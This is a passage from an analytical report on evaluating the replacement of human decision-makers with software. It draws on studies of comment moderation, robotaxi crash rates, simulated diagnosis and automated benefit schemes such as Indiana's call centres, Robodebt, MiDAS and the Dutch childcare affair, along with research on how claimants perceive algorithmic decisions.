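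(*Y*(just above) − *Y*(just below)) / (*D*(just above) − *D*(just below)).

For instance, crossing the threshold might raise the share of comments deleted from 10 to 60 per cent and lower the average number of later violations from 0.25 to 0.20. Crossing it changes the treatment of only half of the comments, so the effect per deletion is −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.1 later violations. The calculation is the same as for lenient and strict officers, with the threshold in place of the officer.

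Commenters with no recent violations had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted in the week after one of their comments was deleted. Those just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23, so deletion cut later violations roughly in half. Over 28 days, the reduction was 0.19 comments. Deletion also reduced rule-breaking in short threads. This reduction was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the original commenter, which suggests that deletion kept other people from joining in. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

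Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that people soon went back to posting as much as before, but the evidence for this is weaker. People wrote about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but the 28-day estimate ranges from 10 fewer to 6 more, which fits either a full recovery or a lasting drop.

The result applies only to borderline comments that Facebook deleted because of their score and would otherwise have left up or hidden. It does not cover an explicit death threat with a score of 0.99, or a joke that the classifier wrongly scored just as high, even though the joke's author may have the best reason to complain. The comparison is also between deletion and hiding, since comments just below the deletion threshold had already crossed the lower threshold for hiding. Deletion may have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing.

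Facebook's systems counted the later violations, which also weakens the outcome measure. An author who learned to spell a threat in a way the classifier misses would count as reformed.

The study's main limitation for evaluating replacement is that software made the decision on both sides of the threshold. The study therefore estimates the effect of deleting a comment, not the effect of replacing moderators with software. Moderators might have deleted different comments, or the same ones a day later.

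### Driverless cars

Software makes all the driving decisions in Waymo's robotaxis. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 per cent lower, with about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human benchmark rate.

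Replacing a human driver is much easier to evaluate than replacing a human who decides on benefits. Crashes can be observed whether a person or the software is driving, so outcomes aren't missing for some decisions. People also agree that fewer injuries are better, and most of the harm happens within seconds, so evaluators don't have to wait for an appeal. The biggest advantage is that people still drive the same streets, which provides new comparison data every day at no cost to Waymo.

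Trips were not randomly assigned to robotaxis and human drivers, however, so the benchmark has to account for differences between the two, and Waymo's method accounts for four of them.

- Reporting. Waymo must report any crash with an alleged injury, but human drivers often don't call the police. America's road-safety regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage 74 per cent.
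- Location. A robotaxi goes where passengers are, often in dense areas with more crashes. If the human rate is 6 per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and people do a fifth of their driving downtown, the city's average is 2. A robotaxi company that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.
- Road type. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82 per cent applies only to surface streets.
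- Units. When two human drivers hit each other, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the benchmark must count vehicles too. An evaluator who counted human crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison understates robotaxis' advantage if they do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and exaggerates it if they do a smaller share. The remaining differences would erase the gap only if they made Waymo's driving conditions more than five times safer than those in the adjusted benchmark, which is hard to believe.

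The right human benchmark depends on what a study is meant to measure. Waymo uses all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, to measure the change from the status quo. A city that expects robotaxis to replace taxi drivers would want a comparison with taxi drivers, who may crash less often than the average motorist. Waymo says that no public data exist for that comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

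Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an outside check of the company's figures by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The institute analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers. In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, while Waymo's own page gives 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Both can be right because the two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the Austin result is a reason to look at each city separately.

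The gain also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so even 271 million miles give little basis for predicting their safety on country roads.

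### Simulated patients

Microsoft's test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, also let AI make the decisions, but nobody's health depended on them. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) accompanied a paper published in *Science* on 22 October. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes how the system imitates a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information about a case, asks questions, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

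This is a better comparison of accuracy than most evaluators get. The researchers could score the AI and the physicians separately, as in the earlier experiments with written cases. The gap is also far too wide to dismiss, although the physicians were generalists and hospitals would usually send cases this difficult to specialists.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation could not show what would have happened to patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to a treatment that works, and a wrong one may be harmless or fatal. The simulation also supplies every test result on request, but real patients may forget a symptom, refuse a biopsy or fail to return. Journals tend to publish cases of people who turned out to have something unusual, so these cases are a poor test of how often the system would wrongly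 diagnose a rare disease in someone who is well.

If researchers had tested the retinal software only on stored photographs, they would have learned about its false alarms but not about its largest effect in the trial, which was that patients had an exam at all. MAI-DxO's accuracy is impressive, but its effect on patients is unknown.

Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's recommendations with doctors', according to Begeek's *DxO* (2026). The study should show whether the system remains accurate with real patients. If doctors still choose the treatment, it will not show how patients fare when the AI chooses.

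### What the successes have in common

In the lending, interviewing, screening and driving studies, the organisation could observe a useful outcome soon after the decision, often because it already recorded it. Lenders track repayments, recruiters track who turns up for work, clinics track appointments, and robotaxi companies must report crashes. People also went on doing the same job alongside the machine. By contrast, an agency that uses software to choose between two claimants for one rehabilitation place may never learn which choice was better, and may have no officers left to compare with the software.

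The organisations also stood to gain from a favourable result. A lender whose AI lost money would probably have switched it off within months, and would have had little reason to give economists the data. The published successes are therefore good evidence that AI can replace people in these jobs, but we can't reliably infer from them how often replacement succeeds.

These studies did not measure some of the later effects of the decisions on people. The lending study covers more than six years, but it follows loans rather than people, so it could not detect whether a refused applicant lost a job because they had no car. The interview study did not follow applicants who got no offer, and the retinal trial ended long before any benefit to patients' eyesight could have appeared. The studies also did not measure what happens to a workforce after the machine takes over completely. The car lender's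 underwriters still handled about half of the applications, which kept them in practice. Near the end of the period, managers sent the machine a larger share because they had gained confidence in it. Any decline in the underwriters' skill after that would have made the machine look better by comparison.

| Study | What people used to do | What the machine took over | Comparator | Main result | Follow-up |
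|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans, Jansen and colleagues | Accept or refuse applications and set the terms | The whole decision | Underwriters, who received a random half of applications | Profit 2.7 points higher, defaults 1.6 points lower | Repayments from 2013 to July 2019 |
| Job interviews, Jabarian and Henkel | Interview applicants and choose whom to hire | The interview only | Human interviewers, assigned at random | 12% more job offers | 30 days in the job |
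| Eye screening, Wolf and colleagues | Examine the retina and diagnose | The diagnosis | Referral to an eye doctor, assigned at random | 100% completed an exam, compared with 22% | 6 months |
| Comment removal, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Find and remove comments | Hiding and deletion | Comments just below the deletion score | About half as many later violations in the first week | 7 to 28 days |
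| Driverless cars, Waymo | Drive | All of the driving | Adjusted crash rates of human drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes per mile | Crashes through June 2026, with no later follow-up of the injured |
| Simulated cases, Microsoft AI | Question patients, order tests and diagnose | All three, in simulation | Generalist physicians on the same kinds of case | 83% correct on hard cases, compared with 36% | None, since no patient was treated |

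## Automated benefit decisions followed over years

Governments began automating benefit decisions long before today's AI existed. The law spells out who qualifies, so programmers could turn much of it into code. Agencies pay the same people for months or years and review their claims periodically, which leaves records that researchers can link to tax data. Benefits therefore provide the longest record of what happens when officials stop judging individual cases.

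Most of this software applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. The commission that investigated Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, called its system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It could do only what its programmers had specified. A current AI model could read a payslip, see that a job had ended in March and ask the claimant about it, so error rates from these schemes are a poor guide to how often AI would be wrong.

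Other lessons do carry over, because they don't depend on how the software reaches its answer. One mistake can affect everyone in the same position, and a government can keep using the software despite warnings. Claimants still have to find out what went wrong and prove it, which may be harder with a learned model because there may be no written rule to point to.

### Indiana's call centres

In 2006 Indiana's governor announced an overhaul of the state's welfare system, which he said suffered from errors, fraud and poor service. The state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion and transferred about 1,500 of its welfare agency's 2,200 employees to IBM's call centres. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) measured the overhaul's effect on three programmes: SNAP, which helps people buy food; TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children;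 and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes.

Before the change, each family had a caseworker who met them in person and guided them through the application. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, and staff took tasks from a computerised queue, so a caller reached a different operator each time. Operators often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letter that followed did not explain the mistake. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Indiana later sued IBM and, in the suit, described a woman who lost Medicaid and then food benefits because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer.

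Indiana kept the final decision on eligibility, so the system did not fully replace human decisions. It mainly removed an earlier step, in which a caseworker who knew the family judged whether a missing page meant they did not qualify or just needed a phone call.

The state switched 12 counties in October 2007, 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May 2008. These 59 counties had 48 per cent of the state's caseload. The state had planned to switch all 92 counties, but it stopped in January 2009 because the system was performing badly, and ended the contract that December.

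### Comparing automated counties with the rest

The unfinished roll-out left 33 counties that never switched. Wu and Meyer excluded the two largest, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because they were so unlike the automated ones. They used the rest to estimate how enrolment would have changed without IBM. If *Y* is the number of people enrolled, the estimated effect is

[ln *Y*(after) − ln *Y*(before)] in automated counties − [ln *Y*(after) − ln *Y*(before)] in never-automated counties.

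Suppose an automated county has 10,000 people on food benefits both before and after the switch, while a recession raises the number in a similar county without the system from 10,000 to 11,500. A before-and-after comparison of the automated county would show no change. The formula gives 0 − 0.14 = −0.14, which means the automated county has about 13 per cent fewer recipients than it would have had without the system. Indiana did go into a recession during the roll-out, which hid part of the fall in the counties that switched in 2008.

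Comparing early counties with late ones would have been a much weaker test. Only seven months separated the first wave from the last, so the late counties could serve as a comparison group for at most seven months. Comparisons between waves contribute only about a tenth of the weight in Wu and Meyer's estimates, and most of the rest comes from comparisons with the counties that never switched.

| Difference in people enrolled | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
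|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the switch | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Six years after the switch | −3%, not statistically significant | None | −2% |

The method assumes that enrolment in the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without IBM. This is plausible because enrolment had followed the same trend in both groups for years beforehand, and unemployment also moved together. Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not run and found that enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely differed between the groups. The automated counties did have slightly fewer people on a disability-related benefit, perhaps because there were no longer caseworkers to tell people about it. Comparisons with neighbouring states gave similar results for SNAP.

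The lasting loss of Medicaid is less certain than the early falls in SNAP and TANF. The state switched counties in groups, so counties in the same group may have shared other changes. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this by treating six regions as the units, the Medicaid estimates were no longer statistically significant over either three or six years.

### Who lost benefits in Indiana

Wu and Meyer linked the welfare records to earlier tax returns and compared the people who joined each programme with those who left. In automated counties, new SNAP recipients had incomes 8.9 per cent lower than the comparison would predict. The system had therefore mostly deterred applicants who were somewhat better off. But people who left SNAP also had incomes 7.9 per cent lower than predicted and were more likely to be disabled, so at renewal the system was removing people who needed the help more.

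Someone with a modest income may decide that applying is too much trouble, but few such people are still enrolled at renewal. Those who remain tend to depend on the benefit, and some are too ill or disorganised to complete the paperwork. These two effects partly cancelled out, so the average person on SNAP was slightly poorer after automation. An agency that looked only at this average would conclude that it was targeting help better. Overpayments also fell in Indiana compared with the rest of the country, so some of the people who lost benefits probably weren't entitled to them.

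How often people had to renew seems to explain most of the difference between the programmes. TANF recipients had to renew every six months, and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who had been enrolled in all three programmes before the switch. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 per cent, SNAP enrolment by 4.2 per cent and Medicaid enrolment hardly at all. Since these were the same people, differences in who used each programme cannot explain the result.

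Indiana lets adults receive TANF for only 24 months, so most of the families enrolled six years later were new. The recovery in the TANF caseload therefore doesn't mean that the families who had lost the money ever got it back.

These results measure enrolment, not hunger, debt or illness. In a summary of the research, the Becker Friedman Institute suggests using the same data to study whether people who lost benefits worked more or turned to other kinds of support. Until someone does, there is strong evidence that people in Indiana lost benefits but much weaker evidence about what happened to them afterwards.

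### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies, contacting the recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for detailed pay records. According to the Royal Commission's overview of its findings, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Robodebt replaced these checks by officers with software that prompted recipients to explain a discrepancy online and raised a debt if they didn't reply or couldn't explain it.

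To calculate the debt, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what someone actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the student owes nothing. Averaging turns the earnings into $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the false debt is

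13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $150) = $2,275.

The scheme could then add a 10 per cent penalty. The commission's expert witness points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

Recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes about earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

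The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, and by December newspapers were reporting obviously false debts. The scheme continued until November 2019, even though evaluators had enough evidence to detect the error. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts for the same reason, but their decisions were unpublished, and the department corrected those cases without changing the system.

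An outside review also failed to stop it. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* has since found that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. A longer study would not have helped much if the department could control what its evaluators saw.

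The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee, in *Accountability and justice*, put the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion it had expected the original package of measures to save.

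These figures measure the money, while the evidence on hunger, distress and suicide comes mainly from testimony. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. This testimony is serious evidence about those families, but it cannot be used to estimate how many deaths the scheme caused. To estimate that, researchers would have to link the debt records to death records and find a comparison group, such as people with similar discrepancies who had not yet received a letter.

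### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the cases. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when they differed. If nobody replied in time, it recorded fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they had found work. MiDAS also spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which is essentially the same error as Robodebt's. People found guilty could owe a penalty of four times the sum in dispute.

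The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in 2017.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the figures don't establish that staff halved the error rate. Staff may have seen more of the cases in which the claimant had replied, which would have been easier to get right. Even with human review, 44 per cent of findings were wrong, which is a very poor result. A finding counts as wrong here if the person had not committed fraud, though some of these people had still received too much money.

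MiDAS ran for almost two years, and claimants had gone to court before the agency stopped letting it decide alone. The agency counted the findings it reversed and refunded about $21 million. Claimants also described bankruptcies and lost homes, but in its review the agency did not measure these or compare them with what happened to similar people MiDAS had not accused.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

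The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. Unlike the other systems described here, its software learned from data. From 2013, a model trained on past applications gave new ones a risk score, and staff examined those with high scores without receiving an explanation of why the model had chosen them. The model chose whom to check in place of a human, much as the British Universal Credit test might, but people still decided whether each parent had to repay. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in the model, was unlawful and discriminatory.

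Most of the financial damage came from an all-or-nothing rule that officials applied. If a parent could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare bill, the tax authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Failing to prove payment of €300 could produce a debt of €12,000. The highest administrative court accepted this rule until October 2019. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent some parents to officials who applied it.

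The harsh recoveries began years before the model was introduced. The national ombudsman criticised them in 2017, and a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

Statistics Netherlands tested whether the affair had made child protection measures more likely, and in 2022 it reported no sign that it had. More than a thousand children of affected parents had been placed in care, and many people blamed the debts. The study used national registers to compare affected families with families that had been similar before the affair. Both groups had more child protection measures than the general population.

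This is much better evidence than a count of children in care, but the registers did not record everything that puts a family at risk. Some of the comparison families may also have been victims whom the authorities had not yet recognised, which would make the estimated effect too small. Even if the average effect was close to zero, the debts could still have led to the removal of particular children.

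### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 for people with no other income. It now pays 370 rand a month, about $23, and software checks applicants against their bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that regulations in April 2022 made the application online-only and in many cases treated the automated result as final. Appeals were also online-only.

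The bank check could count any deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money held for a relative. An official could have asked what the deposit was for, but under the new rules there was often no official involved. Wits University reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated that the grant was meant for about 18.3 million people.

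That fall doesn't measure the software's errors, because the 2022 regulations changed the legal basis of the grant as well as the way people applied, and the government cut the budget by billions of rands. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, which brought the court case, argued that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that the agency rejected 99 per cent of appeals. Even if both figures are right, they don't show how many eligible people went without the grant, because some people never applied and others never appealed.

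In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold and increase the grant over time. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the judge held that the system's design served an ulterior purpose of keeping people out. This matters for an evaluation because more accurate software would not fix a system whose owner intends it to refuse eligible people to save money.

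The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and judges asked whether people who could not afford a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). A policy to replace the grant is waiting for the judgment.

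### Software that grants or renews benefits

Automation can also keep people on a benefit. American states must try to renew Medicaid coverage using data they already hold, such as wage records, before they ask the person for a form. States resumed regular eligibility checks in 2023 after suspending removals during the pandemic. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that about 61 per cent of the people who kept their coverage were renewed automatically. About 25 million people lost coverage, 69 per cent of them for procedural reasons, such as not returning a form, and not because the state had found them ineligible.

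The 61 per cent doesn't measure the effect of automation, because many of those people would have returned a form. Better evidence comes from studies that compare people who faced easier and harder enrolment or renewal. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) used the dates on which an agency scheduled SNAP renewal interviews. People with later dates had less time to rearrange a missed interview and were more than 20 per cent less likely to renew. Those who lost benefits because of a later date were as needy as the average recipient. They lost $600 on average over the following year, and a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. Accurate automatic renewal would spare such people the interview, but the study did not test it.

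Shepard and Wagner, whom Wu and Meyer cite, studied automatic enrolment directly. When Massachusetts stopped automatically placing eligible people in a subsidised health plan and made them choose one, enrolment fell by a third. The people who dropped out tended to be younger, healthier and poorer. Automation clearly helped people get insurance here, but the software only chose a plan for people after the state had made the harder judgement that they were eligible.

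Automatic renewal can also go wrong on a large scale. In August 2023 the federal government warned states that some systems were checking whether a whole household qualified instead of checking each person, as the law required. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a state might demand a form for a child who plainly qualified and end the child's coverage if no form came back. The error affected about 30 states, and nearly half a million people regained coverage.

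In all these systems, much depends on what the software does when information is missing. In Australia and Michigan, if a person didn't respond, a discrepancy could become a debt or a finding of fraud. When Medicaid software finds matching records, it renews coverage even if the person does nothing. If the records don't match and nobody returns the form, the person loses coverage, as in Indiana. Automating these two kinds of decision can do very different amounts of harm, even with the same databases and the same error rate.

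Evaluators will also probably hear less about mistakes that favour the claimant, because people who wrongly keep coverage are less likely to complain than people who wrongly lose it. Automatic renewal could therefore look better than it is unless the agency also checks a random sample of renewals.

### Separating automation from the changes that came with it

Staff ran the first version of Robodebt, which Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" of 2015. Like the later online system, it relied on employers' figures when people did not respond. The false debts therefore came from this rule, and officers who followed it would have produced them too. Automation made it affordable to apply the rule to far more people. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and the online system sent out about 20,000 notices in a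 week.

If the changes made each other's effects worse, it may be impossible to say what share of the harm came from automation. Suppose an agency introduces software and, at the same time, starts requiring claimants to disprove suspected overpayments that the agency previously had to prove. The table uses invented figures to show the share of claimants who would end up with a false debt under each arrangement.

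| | Agency must prove the debt | Claimant must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decide | 2% | 6% |
| Software decides | 2% | 15% |

Introducing the software alone changes nothing, and changing the burden of proof alone adds 4 percentage points. Doing both adds 13. The remaining 9 points,

(15 − 6) − (2 − 2) = 9,

arise only when the agency makes both changes, perhaps because officers would have noticed that some people had never received the letter. Both critics of the software and critics of the rule could truthfully claim that those 9 points would not exist without the thing they object to.

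An evaluator who compares the year before with the year after sees only the rise from 2 per cent to 15 per cent, and can't tell whether the economy caused some of it. Evaluators face this problem in South Africa and Michigan, where the changes applied everywhere at once. Introducing the whole package in some areas first, as Indiana did, makes it possible to account for the economy, but still gives only the total effect of 13 points. Wu and Meyer can therefore estimate the combined effect of IBM's system, the loss of personal caseworkers, the move to a private company and the lower tolerance for mistakes, but they can't tell how an online system would have done if families had kept their caseworkers.

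To fill in the whole table, an agency would have to introduce the changes separately. With 40 offices, it could randomly assign ten to each arrangement. Or it could change the burden of proof in every office and automate half of them a year later, but then it would not learn the software's effect under the old rule. Testing a burden of proof that seems unfair would be hard to justify, but governments have introduced such rules for everyone without any test.

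Some causes can be identified without a comparison group. If an auditor recalculates a student's debt using actual fortnightly earnings and gets zero, income averaging caused that debt. This method works for fixed rules if the agency shares them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Recalculation is much less useful for later harms, because it cannot show whether the student would have left university even without the debt.

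### Scandals and quiet successes

These cases are also a biased sample. Australia held a Royal Commission because Robodebt had failed, and a system that paid people correctly for ten years would not have prompted one. The inquiries are good evidence of how automated decisions go wrong, but counting them would exaggerate how often they do.

The same bias affects the Indiana study, even though it is far more rigorous than most inquiries. Wu and Meyer could compare counties over six years because the system performed so badly that the state stopped the roll-out. If the system had worked, Indiana would have switched all 92 counties, leaving no unswitched counties for a long-run comparison.

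Failures can also go unnoticed. People who lose a small benefit may assume that the decision was right, and the poorest may be the least able to appeal or find a lawyer. It is therefore unclear how unrepresentative the known scandals are of automated benefit systems in general. Researchers could find out by randomly sampling systems from a complete register, before anyone knows which ones have failed, and re-examining a random set of decisions from each.

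## Measuring the effects on the people decided about

Re-examining a refusal can show that it was wrong, but not whether the claimant fell behind with the rent, felt humiliated or decided never to apply for anything again. Researchers have to collect that information in other ways, and many have done so by asking people to imagine a decision.

### Vignette studies

In a vignette study, participants read about a hypothetical decision and rate it. One group might read that an officer refused a disability claim and another that software refused it, with everything else the same. Because the researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a clear difference in ratings to whether the officer or the software made the decision. These studies are cheap, and because nobody loses any money, researchers can ask about decisions they could never impose on real claimants.

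*The future of artificial intelligence at work* (Langer and Landers) warned that relying too heavily on vignettes might make the field's findings hard to generalise. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) has since pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants. It found that people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and were less keen to work for organisations that used them. The strength of these reactions depended partly on whether the algorithm made the decision or only supported it, which fits Langer and Landers' conclusion that people react differently when a human keeps some control.

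Studies often measure these effects in little detail. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, lists several studies that used a short set of rating scales, and one that measured fairness with a single question on a seven-point scale. A rating of 3 instead of 5 doesn't show whether someone would appeal, warn their friends not to apply, or do nothing.

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) used vignettes to ask Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The public servant would take eight weeks. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 per cent more claims. Participants scored each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average,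 they would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved.

In a British version about Universal Credit, participants accepted 5 points per week, twice as many as in the other country. But the public servant's decision took four weeks in the British version instead of eight, so people in both countries accepted about 0.2 points for each 1 per cent of the wait saved. They may have been responding to the proportion saved, whereas a claimant who has run out of money for food would care about how many weeks were saved.

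Current claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 and 4.2 points, and the British participants did so even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Only about a fifth of the representative American sample were claimants, so an agency that designed its software around the average answer would mostly be following the preferences of non-claimants.

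### Hypothetical and real reactions

People may react differently when a decision is real than when it is hypothetical. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations more negatively than to the alternative, but the gap was smaller in more realistic studies. It also shrank over time, and for judgements of competence it was close to zero in the most recent years. Old vignette studies may therefore exaggerate how much people object to AI today. But the average covers many kinds of product and service, and in Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, Valenzuela notes that responses were most negative in high-stakes areas such as law and social welfare.

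What people do can also differ from what they tell researchers. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 327 studies of customers and found that people could be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but still chose and bought from them as they would from human staff. This result probably doesn't carry over to benefits claimants. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can shop elsewhere, but a claimant has only one agency to apply to, so her using its software is poor evidence that she accepts it.

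Whether people prefer AI or a human also depends on the task. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. For one version of the analysis, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an average preference for AI of 0.20 standard deviations on such tasks, and for humans of 0.36 to 0.70 on the others. Even on the tasks where people preferred AI on average, the results varied so much that a new study could easily find the opposite. Many people probably think a disability claim calls for personal treatment, although checking a claimant's age does not.

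Some experiments come closer to a real decision. *Applicant reactions to algorithm- versus recruiter-based evaluations of an asynchronous video interview* (Oostrom, Holtrop and colleagues) found that participants who were told an algorithm had analysed their own video interview considered this creepier and less fair than an evaluation by a recruiter. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) had 43 people use a simulated public-service kiosk while a hidden researcher played the part of the AI. These participants were reacting to a system they had used, but they did not risk losing a real benefit. For this reason, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports a proposal to study fairness within live systems.

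In a live system, people's answers depend on when they are asked. MCML's *How Fair Does AI Seem in Job Interviews?* (2026) describes a study in which applicants mostly trusted the AI avatars that interviewed them until they received a rejection. A benefits agency that surveys people when they submit their claims could miss most of the dissatisfaction.

The evaluation also has to analyse paid and refused claimants separately. Suppose paid claimants rate the agency's fairness at 8 out of 10 and refused claimants rate it at 4, whether an officer or the software decides. If officers refuse 30 per cent of claims and the software refuses 50 per cent, the average rating falls from 6.8 to 6.0. The extra refusals account for the whole fall, so it doesn't show that claimants mind software making the decision.

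Perceived unfairness does not prove discrimination either. In the avatar study, the people who felt most unfairly treated were those who matched the avatar in either gender or skin colour, not those who differed from it most. Kasneci, one of the researchers, points out in a press release carried by Presseportal that people may perceive an AI as unfair even if its developers trained it without bias. The feeling may still matter, because someone who feels cheated may not apply again. But the agency needs other evidence of whether the software treats groups differently.

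Answers also depend on what people were thinking about just before. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a 2026 experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated, in random order, how likely AI and human recruiters would be to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring. They were more worried about human recruiters if they had considered AI first, and less worried about AI if they had considered human recruiters first.

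This makes it harder to compare surveys from before and after a system's launch. Satisfaction with officers might fall when the agency announces its software, even if the officers are working exactly as before, because claimants now have an alternative in mind. An evaluator can randomise the order of the questions, and ask some claimants only about officers and others only about the software. But if the launch changes how everyone judges officers, a survey from before the launch is no longer a fair baseline.

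### Interviews and work with claimants

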